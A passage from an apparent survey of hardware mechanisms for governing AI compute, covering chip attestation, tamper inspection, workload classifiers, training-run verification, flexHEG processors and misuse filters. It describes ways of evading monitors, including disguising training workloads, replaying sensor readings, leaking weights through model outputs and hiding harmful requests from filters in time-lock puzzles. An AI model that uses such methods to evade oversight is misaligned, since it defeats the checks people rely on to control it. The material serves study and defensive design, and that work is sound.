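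Suppose the approved grid agent stays within its budget and uses only approved tools, but cuts off power to a hospital for an hour during a storm. The attestation would show no violation. To decide whether the agent was to blame, a tribunal would need engineers' testimony, the grid's records and some idea of what a competent human operator would have done.

Chandra and colleagues argue that permission to run does not depend on the harm verifier, because it is calculated only from the contributions and the certified limits. That is true of the calculation, but evaluators must judge what the agent might do before they can certify the limits, and their tests can have the same weaknesses as the one with the 92% score. The scheme therefore needs human judgment both before and after the run.

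The scheme suits agents whose results are easy to establish, such as whether the grid stayed up or a fund lost money. Chandra and colleagues rate content moderation as only a medium fit because people would dispute what counts as harm. They consider general-purpose chatbots a poor fit, partly because a chatbot has no defined community of affected people and its harm is not proportional to the computation it uses. They also leave unsolved the major problem that an agent could manipulate the people who vote on it.

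### Tamper evidence and inspection

Attestation depends on the machine keeping its keys secret and measuring its software honestly. Researchers have shown that someone with physical access can defeat some of these protections. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) explains that companies do not typically design such commercial mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Gu's team and *PAL\*M* both exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their analyses. That may be reasonable for a customer renting chips from a reputable cloud company, but it is a serious omission if the chips' owner is a government that wants to cheat on a treaty.

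*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September follow-up to Ansari's hardware survey, rates 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but the paper rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that is itself running the model.

Ansari's earlier survey proposes a more modest goal than perfect tamper resistance. Companies trying to save money would mostly attack the software, and signed firmware and secure boot can address that. Well-funded criminal groups could attack some chips physically, so the protection has to make cheating cost more than compliance. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive. Ansari therefore thinks it is enough for states' tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The International Atomic Energy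 Agency monitors nuclear material on a similar principle.

Inspecting a random sample of chips could be enough to detect tampering. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and its owner has tampered with 100 of them. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random and can recognise the signs of tampering, the chance that they miss all 100 is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. The owner would be taking a large risk to gain 1% of the site's computing power.

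The calculation is much less reassuring for attested evaluations, because a cheat may need only one compromised machine. That machine could sign a false report that a dangerous model scored 92%, and inspecting 300 of 10,000 chips would have only a 3% chance of including the compromised one. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the test machine themselves or bringing their own. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation on different vendors' TEEs, so that people who distrust one vendor can rely on another. However, a flaw in any one of the TEEs could leak the weights or the questions.

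Ansari considers supply chain compromise a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacture could affect an entire production run. Comparing the chips with one another would not reveal it, so inspectors would have to compare them with the intended design, much of which NVIDIA keeps secret.

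## Telling what kind of work a chip is doing

An attestation covers work that an operator has chosen to run in a protected environment and report. Controlling other work requires recognising it from the outside. NVIDIA tried this in 2021, when it began selling mass-market graphics cards that slowed down if they mined cryptocurrency.

### A limiter on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA announced that the driver for its new RTX 3060 graphics card, due on February 25, 2021, would detect Ethereum mining and slow it by about half. Cards were scarce, and NVIDIA wanted more of them to reach gamers. Mining Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, meant repeating one calculation with different inputs, which graphics cards did well. *Nvidia beta driver removes GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining limiter* (Knight, 2021) cites a calculator that put the profit from a single RTX 3070 at more than $180 a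 month. NVIDIA spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

The limiter cut mining speed by about as much as promised. An RTX 3060 computed 21.7 million hashes (attempts at the calculation) a second with the limiter and over 41 million without it, according to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021). Reviewers could measure the higher figure less than three weeks after the launch because NVIDIA had published a driver that disabled the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes the company's explanation that a developer driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it.

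Later cards also had limiters, but the makers of one mining program found a way to run them at about 70% of full speed. About a year after the first limiter, PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported a full bypass on the RTX 3080 Ti, which raised the card's rate from 85–88 million hashes a second to 117 million.

The developer driver exposed a failure to protect the speed limit, not a failure to detect mining. Cards had been slowing down when they mined, so the detection worked. The driver came from NVIDIA, so a check that accepts only the manufacturer's software would presumably have accepted it. The later bypass is harder to classify, because a miner can get full speed either by hiding the work from the detector or by disabling the limit.

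The case shows that a manufacturer can sell a chip that restricts only one kind of work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) cites it as a precedent for enforcing rules through firmware. The case is weaker evidence about how long such a limit would last in a data centre. Miners owned their cards, worked in private and risked no penalty, whereas a company with 100,000 accelerators could face inspections and fines.

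Ethereum mining is a poor guide to how easily a chip could recognise AI work. Miners all had to use the same public algorithm, because changing the calculation would have made their results worthless, whereas AI developers write their own programs and can rewrite them.

### What data centres already record

Cloud companies already collect evidence about what their customers' machines are doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which draws partly on interviews with six commercial providers, sets out what they typically hold:

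| Record | Contents | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer disguise the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster readings | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine readings | How busy the accelerators and their memory are | Some do | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
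| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

Billing records can answer some questions without anyone classifying the work. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for a month. At the chips' peak rate of about 10^15 operations a second, the customer could perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the EU's threshold. The customer could exceed this limit by also renting chips elsewhere.

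Power readings are less specific. Ansari reports that training BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A climate simulation on the same machines could draw a similar amount. He found no published study of how often a detector based on power alone would mistake other work for training.

A log could also hold hashed snapshots of a model's weights, taken from the chips' memory. These would tie the record to a particular model without revealing the weights.

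### What the 95% figure measured

In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier that identified which neural network a job was running, with 95% accuracy on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing centre. The data came from 3,430 labelled jobs, all of them AI training, which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, divide into 26 classes of network. Papers on AI governance cite the 95% result, and Ansari describes the classifier as identifying AI training. But because the labelled data included no other kind of work, the result doesn't show that the classifier could tell AI training from a climate simulation.

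The classifier used seven readings from each GPU: how busy the chip and its memory were, the temperature of each, the amounts of used and free memory, and the power draw. Its accuracy peaked at about 90% on one continuous stretch of readings and exceeded 95% on summaries from across the whole job. This is impressive because the classifier had to tell apart networks that were all in training, and these resemble one another more than training resembles many other kinds of work.

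The score may still be somewhat too high. Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided the data by GPU rather than by job, so a job that ran on several GPUs could have contributed similar records to both the training and test data. Nobody in the study was trying to disguise a job, either. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if every false alarm went to a regulator.

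### Telling training from inference

When a model answers a request, data passes forward through its layers. A training step adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. An optimizer update then changes the weights. Training on a given number of tokens therefore takes about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone.

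Rahman and Tajdari tested whether nine basic GPU readings, taken once a second, are enough to tell what kind of work a chip is doing. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine GPU models. Their classifier, which combines the predictions of a set of decision trees, correctly identified whether a chip was training in 98.2% of cases. On ordinary work, it was at least 99% accurate for a GPU model that was not in its training data.

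The classifier wrongly flagged other work as training in about 3% of its verdicts on that work. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs and no training, that rate would produce roughly 300 false alarms in every half-minute window. An inspector could concentrate on chips that the classifier flags repeatedly, but a harmless job that looks like training once may well do so again.

The researchers then tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining it after each round. To imitate an unfamiliar trick, they left one family out of the training data and tested the classifier on it. The classifier averaged 95.2% on disguises designed without inside knowledge, but caught only 43% to 87% when the designers had studied an earlier version of it.

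These results also hold only if the readings are genuine. An owner who controls the software could replay old readings from permitted work while doing something else. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by measuring the chip from outside. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. A classifier used these recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. The optimizer update was especially recognisable, probably because it spends most of its time waiting for memory, which produces a brief dip in power.

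Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. When they trained the classifier on three disguises and tested it on the remaining one, it caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the disguises and 48% to 88% for the hardest. Adding a rule for detecting the power dip raised the rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%. But they added the rule to catch that disguise, so the improvement is weaker evidence about disguises nobody has tried.

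The external probe has so far worked on one GPU, and using it for enforcement would require access to the cables and probably continuous monitoring on site. Saleh K. explores a method that doesn't require trusting either the chip or its host computer. It times test computations while other work competes for the chip and its memory, and the delays indicate how heavily the chip is being used.

Disguising a workload slows it down, but as with throttling, the owner can compensate by using more chips or more time. This is a serious burden for a run on 100,000 accelerators but a small one for someone fine-tuning an existing model over a weekend.

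### Watching the links between chips

Large training runs leave more evidence because the chips have to exchange results as they work. This produces regular traffic patterns that differ from those of ordinary inference. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training when it ran on several GPUs at once.

Traffic can also help show which chips took part in a run, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes as important for checking that a developer's report is complete. The same paper describes a way to restrict large runs without classifying the chips' work. Chips in a fixed group could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with chips outside it, so an owner would struggle to combine many groups. Training methods that need much less traffic between chips would weaken this restriction.

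*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers it very difficult to install monitoring equipment on the links between individual chips, which carry terabytes a second. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to modify, but monitoring them reveals less of the computation. Confidential computing, which makes attested tests possible, can also prevent monitoring equipment from reading the data that accelerators exchange, because it encrypts that data.

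Another option is to monitor the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that would hash the data entering and leaving. The operator would keep the originals. An inspector could later pick some hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the declared work. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

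Nobody has built the gateway yet, and even with it, an operator could hide information in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get past the checks. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They think more exact replays of the computation could prevent much of this leakage. Somebody else would have to decide which work their design should allow.

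### Checking a declared training run

Shavit's 2023 scheme goes further than detecting training, because it lets inspectors check what a training run consisted of. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it.
2. For every run, the owner keeps a "training transcript", which contains the data in order, the settings and copies of the weights at intervals. The inspectors receive only hashes of it.
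3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a registry, examine them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The owner has to produce a transcript that explains each hash. On a separate group of machines that both sides trust, software repeats parts of the training to check that it leads to the recorded weights.
5. Software on the same machines checks whether the run obeyed the rules, without showing the data to the inspectors.

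The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an owner who knew when to expect one could swap in other weights. The scheme also depends on data and settings almost completely determining the weights that training produces. An owner would probably find it very hard to invent a different history that leads to the same weights.

As in a search for tampering, inspectors could examine a random sample of the chips. Suppose a rule caps training runs at just under 10^25 operations, and an owner of 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model with twice that many. Only snapshots from the second half reveal the violation. If that half takes 30 days at the chips' peak rate, it occupies about 3,800 of them, or 3.8%. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have recorded at least one. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of containing the evidence, and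 the chance that inspectors miss it on all of s chips is

(1 − 0.036)^s

This falls to 10% after 63 chips. Repeating the inspection every month would take around 770 chips a year. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need 24,300 for a cap at the level of GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 operations, but only 60 for a cap of 1.3 × 10^26.

Accelerators do other work besides training neural networks, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to recognise training. His scheme therefore exempts some chips from monitoring until someone finds a way. The classifiers published in 2026 could narrow that exemption. The snapshot firmware is still a proposal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as medium and estimates that it would take one to five years.

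### Proof-of-learning and what followed

Shavit's replay step builds on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a model. The developer saves the weights every k steps. A verifier picks some of these checkpoints, starts from the saved weights Wᵢ, and repeats the next k steps with the recorded data. If the result is W′ᵢ₊ₖ, the verifier accepts that part of the record when

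‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The double bars denote the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance, which is needed because tiny hardware-level differences build up even when two runs follow the same steps.

Researchers later found ways to forge records that passed this test with less work than honest training, as *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Shavit's version is harder to secure because a cheating owner knows the model's true history and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training itself.

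Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two defences. First, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. Second, the verifier checks whether the model was trained on the declared data by looking for the temporary improvement that models show on examples they have just seen. These methods caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. But a model can pass the second check even if the developer also trained it on undeclared data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that this kind of test could not reliably detect such additions.

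Liu and Sharma's own system makes a signed record of every training step, including a compact fingerprint of the weights, and repeats about 1% of the steps at random. In tests on two GPUs with models of up to 2 billion weights, it made training at most 19% longer. It detected undeclared data almost every time when there was enough to plant harmful behaviour in a model. The practical version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machine, and they assume the developer cannot alter or imitate the program. That may be reasonable for researchers competing on a leaderboard, but it is a large assumption to make about a government.

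Nguyen and colleagues worked with much smaller models, of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, but their results help explain why replay is necessary. They first looked for cheating in statistics about each training step. A fabricated record that copied real statistics looked no more suspicious than a genuine one, so they also repeated randomly chosen segments of the training. As with sampled chips, the number of checks needed depends on how much is false. If 10% of the segments are false, 22 checks give a 90% chance of catching the fraud, but if only 1% are false, it takes about 230. The procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier also trained a reference model. Few verifiers could afford that much computation for a frontier model.

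Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing its data, could in principle remove the need for replay. Liu and Sharma consider them usually too slow for training. One system they cite needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, 1/200 the size of their largest model.

Proof that one run was reported honestly doesn't rule out a second, undeclared run. Billing records or a chip registry can help reveal one. If an owner's chips were busy long enough to perform 10^25 operations and the declared work accounts for only 6 × 10^24, an inspector can ask what the chips did the rest of the time.

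### The same computation for different purposes

Unlike power readings and traffic patterns, training transcripts give inspectors' software access to the training data. Shavit suggests checking whether a training set contains code for exploiting security flaws, or whether the finished model scores above an agreed limit on a test of dangerous abilities. People would have to decide which code counts and where to set the limit.

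Even the complete data may not reveal what a model is for. Suppose two laboratories train the same network on the same database of proteins, some of them toxic. One wants to screen orders to companies that make DNA, so that nobody can buy the genes for a toxin. The other wants to design new toxins. Both runs have backward passes and the same dips in power, and both transcripts pass a replay. Shavit makes a similar point that an observer can't easily tell the training of a beneficial model from that of a criminal one, because both use the same chips and only the code and data might differ, though in this example the data is also the same.

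Physical measurements are better suited to enforcing rules about the type of computation, such as an agreement that allows inference but restricts large training runs. Even then, the line between the two can be unclear, because in reinforcement learning a model often generates many answers before each update to its weights, so much of the training run is inference. And if a finished model helps someone make a pathogen, a detector would correctly classify the work as inference, which the agreement allows.

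Evidence of the second laboratory's purpose might be in its emails or equipment orders, but nobody may have written that purpose down.

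## A secure processor that checks changeable rules

Most of the mechanisms above deal with one kind of rule, such as a limit on clock cycles or on a chip's location. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposal to put a small programmable computer beside each accelerator, so people could change the rules after the chips were sold. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple set out the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They mainly want to let rival states check each other's AI projects without revealing their own models or finding an inspector they all trust.

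### The processor and its enclosure

The guarantee processor is the small computer. In the strongest version, it sits on the accelerator's data path, so everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call a component in this position an interlock. It can read, encrypt or block data, and its design depends little on the accelerator's internals, which makes it easier to adapt to another manufacturer's chip. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting the traffic with its main memory about 11%. The higher figure for memory is one reason to keep it inside the same protective enclosure.

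The enclosure stops the owner from cutting the guarantee processor out of the circuit. Fine conductors run through its walls, and sensors measure their resistance or capacitance, which changes if somebody drills through. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in temperature, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. After a breach, the device erases its secret keys, including the one that signs its reports. It could also destroy the accelerator, for example by discharging capacitors through it or igniting nanothermite, which releases intense heat. The tamper circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

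A cheaper enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would not deter a state that openly abandons an agreement. To enforce a rule against such a state, the accelerator must stop working before anyone can remove it from the guarantee processor's control.

Sealed enclosures are hard to use in data centres because chips run hot and break. A single accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure must let out without giving an attacker a way in. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. Designers could put spare chips in each enclosure, but a larger enclosure has more surface to attack and gives a successful attacker more chips at once. Ansari considers a single enclosed processor easier to protect physically than a mechanism spread across the chip, but notes that it is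 also a single point of failure.

The plans and code would be public so that outsiders could look for backdoors and compare finished chips with the design. One version would use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree. To catch devices altered during manufacturing, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests thoroughly testing one finished device in every thousand. This would have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100.

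### Who can change the rules

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, and an update works as follows:

1. The owner loads the new firmware together with signatures from the approvers, who might be governments.
2. The processor hashes the firmware and checks each signature against its stored list of public keys, counting each approver once.
3. If at least k of the n approvers have signed, the processor installs the update.
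4. The update carries an expiry date. If that date passes without a replacement, the chip locks or returns to a restrictive set of baseline rules.

An update can also change the list of approvers or the number of signatures needed. A group of allies could therefore start the system and add other countries later without making new chips.

The expiry date forces owners to accept new rules. If updates last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. In *flexHEG*, a talk about the design, Dalrymple (2025) wants it to be possible to change the rules perhaps every 10 minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. But if rules also expired that quickly, a brief fault or dispute could stop every chip, as with very short licences.

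In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, all the approvers have to sign a new rule, but a majority can extend the old one. Each approver's veto protects a state from rules aimed at its own chips or companies. It also lets the approver least worried about a risk block a rule against it. Because a majority can extend the old rule, one approver can't shut down the system by refusing to sign anything.

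Suppose three approvers agree to halve the limit on training runs. Any two of them could also secretly sign an extension of the old rule and keep using it in some of their data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer rule existed. Two approvers could also refuse to extend anything until the third met their demands. This would stop their own chips too, unless they had found a way around the mechanism. Possible remedies include making chips attest to their firmware version and keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of the second remedy to further research.

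Permanent baseline rules could limit the approvers' power, for instance by always allowing small clusters to run. Aarne and Petrie compare them to a bill of rights. But nobody could reliably fix a mistake in these rules, because owners could always fall back on them. Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. That would suit a world that began with very strict limits after an accident, but it would prevent new restrictions when a new danger appeared.

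States might instead use the processors only to report what their chips have done. To compare the two approaches, Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of an agreement between two powers, in which neither gains by cheating if

U × (1 − p) × w < 1

Here U is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, p is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the probability that the first side to cheat wins. If U is 1.5 and p is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only when w is above 74%. These numbers are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If U is 2 instead, the threshold falls to 56%. Enforcement makes cheating harder, but it could also raise w, because a state that found a flaw in the devices could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked.

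### Time, cost and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne consider four ways to build the system:

| Option | What has to change | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE | Programs on the host computer | Soonest | Can report on work but cannot stop the owner from running other software |
| Firmware | Code on processors already in the hardware | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Needs the manufacturer's signature; physical attacks as the chip starts up |
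| Retrofit | A new part, such as a network card, and an enclosure | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
| Built into new chips | The accelerator itself | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Needs the manufacturer's help and does nothing for existing chips |

The last estimate is that changing the leading chip designs would take one to four years from when a manufacturer begins serious work. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier.

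Petrie and Aarne favour the network card as a starting point for outside developers. It already handles the traffic between servers, often encrypts it, and can read the accelerator's memory. Amazon uses its own network cards as a security boundary. But not all communication between chips in the same server passes through the network card, and large cloud companies might resist replacing equipment they designed themselves.

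They estimate that a major outside effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. Its separate projects would take about 50 to 90 person-years in total, not counting the work of combining the results into a working system. The largest projects are the guarantee processor and a reliable way to record what the accelerators compute. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme costing around $30 million. It would aim for a prototype at technology readiness level 5 or 6, which is near-term rather than deployable on Ansari's scale.

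Developers have built much less than this. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. The prototype was not intended to meet all of the paper's security requirements, and the version demonstrated in November 2024 was not ready for deployment.

These parts were still missing in 2026. In May, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) noted that the security guarantees of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks and that new hardware protections take years to develop. In July, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) listed a tamper-resistant GPU module among its suggested research projects. Software for related purposes is moving faster. The company OPAQUE has published an open standard that ties a model's weights to approved hardware, but *A new open standard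 locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. Petrie and Aarne's goal of having flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction, now looks very unlikely to be met.

### Following a limit on training

Suppose the approvers set a rule that no model may take more than 10^26 operations to train. A compute licence counts everything a chip does, so somebody has to work out which operations went into which model. Petrie and Aarne's protocol avoids this by attaching the count to the data:

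1. Each accelerator restarts with an empty memory. Its guarantee processor gives it a new session number and a count of zero.
2. The guarantee processor counts the operations as the accelerator works.
3. When the accelerator sends out data, the guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip whose work could have influenced that data, with a count for each.
4. The guarantee processor at the receiving end merges this log with its own. Where both list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.
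5. The guarantee processor adds up the counts and blocks any operation that would take the total past 10^26.

The log keeps a separate count for each chip to avoid counting the same work twice. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, the true total is 3,000. If the log kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Even for a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

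A developer could try to hide earlier work by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as if it were new data. To counter this, the guarantee processor could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had signed the data's hash, or only after a delay. With a three-month delay, a developer who split 10^27 operations across ten runs would have to wait at least 27 months.

The guarantee processor also has to verify that the accelerator did the declared work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it repeat a random part of each calculation and compare the results. They would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, enough to check one of that chip's 192 main computing units.

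The count can still miss relevant work. If a developer generated a million practice answers and trained only on the best few, the log would leave out work that went only into the discarded answers. A developer could also train several specialised models separately, each below the limit, and later combine them into one system. The guarantee processors would treat these as separate models, so a regulator would have to ask what the developer planned to do with them. But the rule itself requires only counting, adding and comparing, which a small processor can do without information about the model's purpose.

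### Following a rule about misuse

Now suppose the rule is "deploy this model only with an approved misuse filter". The flexHEG reports call this controlled deployment and leave many details open, but it could work like this:

1. The devices that trained the model encrypt its weights so that only approved flexHEG devices can decrypt them.
2. A device that wants the weights first attests to its firmware and rules.
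3. Its guarantee processor hashes the filter and compares the hash with the approved one. If they differ, the model doesn't run.
4. The accelerator runs the filter on each request and answer. The guarantee processor releases an answer only if the filter has passed it.

This design would improve on publishing a model's weights with a separate filter that anyone can delete. The owner would have to defeat the hardware to remove the filter, replace it with a weaker one, change its verdict or copy the weights to an ordinary computer. The owner could still keep conversations private, since no outsider would need to read them.

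However, the filter has to interpret the text. Suppose someone asks the model to find security flaws in a hospital's drug pump software. The request could come from the manufacturer, which wants to fix the flaws, or from a criminal who wants to extort the hospital. The filter may receive the same text from both, and the guarantee processor receives only the filter's verdict. Aarne and Petrie use a similar example to explain why they don't expect hardware rules to detect malicious use in general, arguing that malice usually lies in what somebody does with a result.

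The filter can also miss harm that is evident in the text. If the approvers chose Llama Guard 3 and it performed as it did in Jin and colleagues' test, about 460 of every 1,000 harmful requests would get through even if the hardware worked perfectly. The approvers could install a better filter through an update, but people would have to build and test it first.

Some narrower rules would rely less on a filter's judgment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that simple detectors on the guarantee processor might recognise certain kinds of biological data and block their use. This would also stop vaccine researchers without an exemption. Another rule could require operators to spend a minimum amount of computation on supervising their models. The hardware could verify the amount, but a useless supervisor could use as much computation as a good one.

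Supporters originally expected local checking to remove the need for chip registries, location checks and even human inspections (*flex HEGs memo*, 2024). By 2025, Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple considered this infeasible, at least for early versions, partly because a chip cannot observe malicious intent and partly because nobody could justify so much trust in an untried device. Aarne and Petrie's plan includes both a registry and random inspections.

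### Running only code that carries a proof

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro hope for a stronger kind of hardware that would run a program only if it came with a mathematical proof that it obeyed a specification. The idea builds on proof-carrying code, in which the supplier writes a program and a proof in a formal language, and a small checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. If any step fails, the program doesn't run.

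Checking a proof is routine, though finding one can be extremely hard. Even a superintelligent system couldn't produce a valid proof of a false statement. A simple processor could therefore check a program written by an AI far more capable than any human programmer, without trusting the AI or understanding its methods.

This approach also avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no general procedure can examine any program and always correctly decide whether it will behave in a given way. A proof checker doesn't have to decide this, because it rejects every program that comes without a valid proof. Some of those programs would have behaved well, so the hardware is again enforcing a stricter rule than the one people care about. Neural networks are harder to write proofs for, because nobody knows how to prove much about the behaviour of billions of learned weights.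 Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to help by extracting what a network has learned and turning it into code that is easier to verify.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that such a proof shows only that a program meets a formal specification. Somebody still has to establish that the specification correctly describes the world. Dickson doubts that anyone could do this for the most serious AI threats, which involve things as complicated as human bodies and societies.

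Engineers might prove, for example, that the software in a machine that makes DNA never produces a sequence on a list of known toxins and viruses. The proof would be valuable because customers couldn't exploit a bug to get around the list. But it wouldn't show that the list was complete, or that customers couldn't join permitted pieces into a forbidden sequence.

A specification can be cautious instead of complete. The DNA machine could make only sequences that biologists had already approved, which would block unknown toxins but also many useful sequences. This approach works well where people can tolerate a short list of permitted actions, but poorly for a general-purpose chatbot, whose value comes from answering questions nobody anticipated.

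Another reply is to use proofs for the security mechanism itself, which is easier to specify. Dalrymple argues that this is achievable for software, citing HACMS, an American defence research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs. He is less certain about physical attacks. He thinks it should be possible to list every way that information could leave an enclosure and block each one with noise, since any signal has to cross the enclosure's surface. Dickson's objection applies here too, because a proof that no secret escapes depends on the list of escape routes being complete, although such a list is much easier to get right than a definition of harm.

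AI has since greatly reduced the work people must do to produce these proofs. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a type of processor cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is progress towards a guarantee processor whose software nobody can hack. But the proven statement is narrow. Writing it didn't require a definition of "harm", and making proofs easier to produce doesn't provide one. An AI could draft a definition, but people would still have to decide whether it matched what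 they meant.

### What a weak filter has to miss

Without a formal definition of harm, the misuse rule depends on a filter. The small guarantee processor is easier to audit and protect than the accelerator, but a filter small enough to run on it may miss some harmful prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

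Their argument uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until somebody has done a set amount of computation. The best-known kind starts with a number x and asks for

x^(2^T) mod N

which means squaring x a total of T times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number N each time. Every squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows the prime factors of N and can use them to take a shortcut. A puzzle that takes seconds to make can therefore take hours to solve.

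An attacker could lock a harmful request inside such a puzzle, made so that the model has time to solve it and the filter doesn't. The attacker then hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt, for instance by encoding it in the choice between equally natural words. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, so it has to let both through or block both. If the prompt gets through, the model recovers the puzzle, solves it and answers the hidden request.

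The result assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also requires that harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message and that the filter has less computing time than the model. The theorem shows that vulnerable models exist by constructing models built to find the puzzle and follow the instructions inside. It doesn't show that today's chatbots would do this. An ordinary chatbot would probably make mistakes if it had to square huge numbers thousands of times by itself, though an agent that can run code would manage easily.

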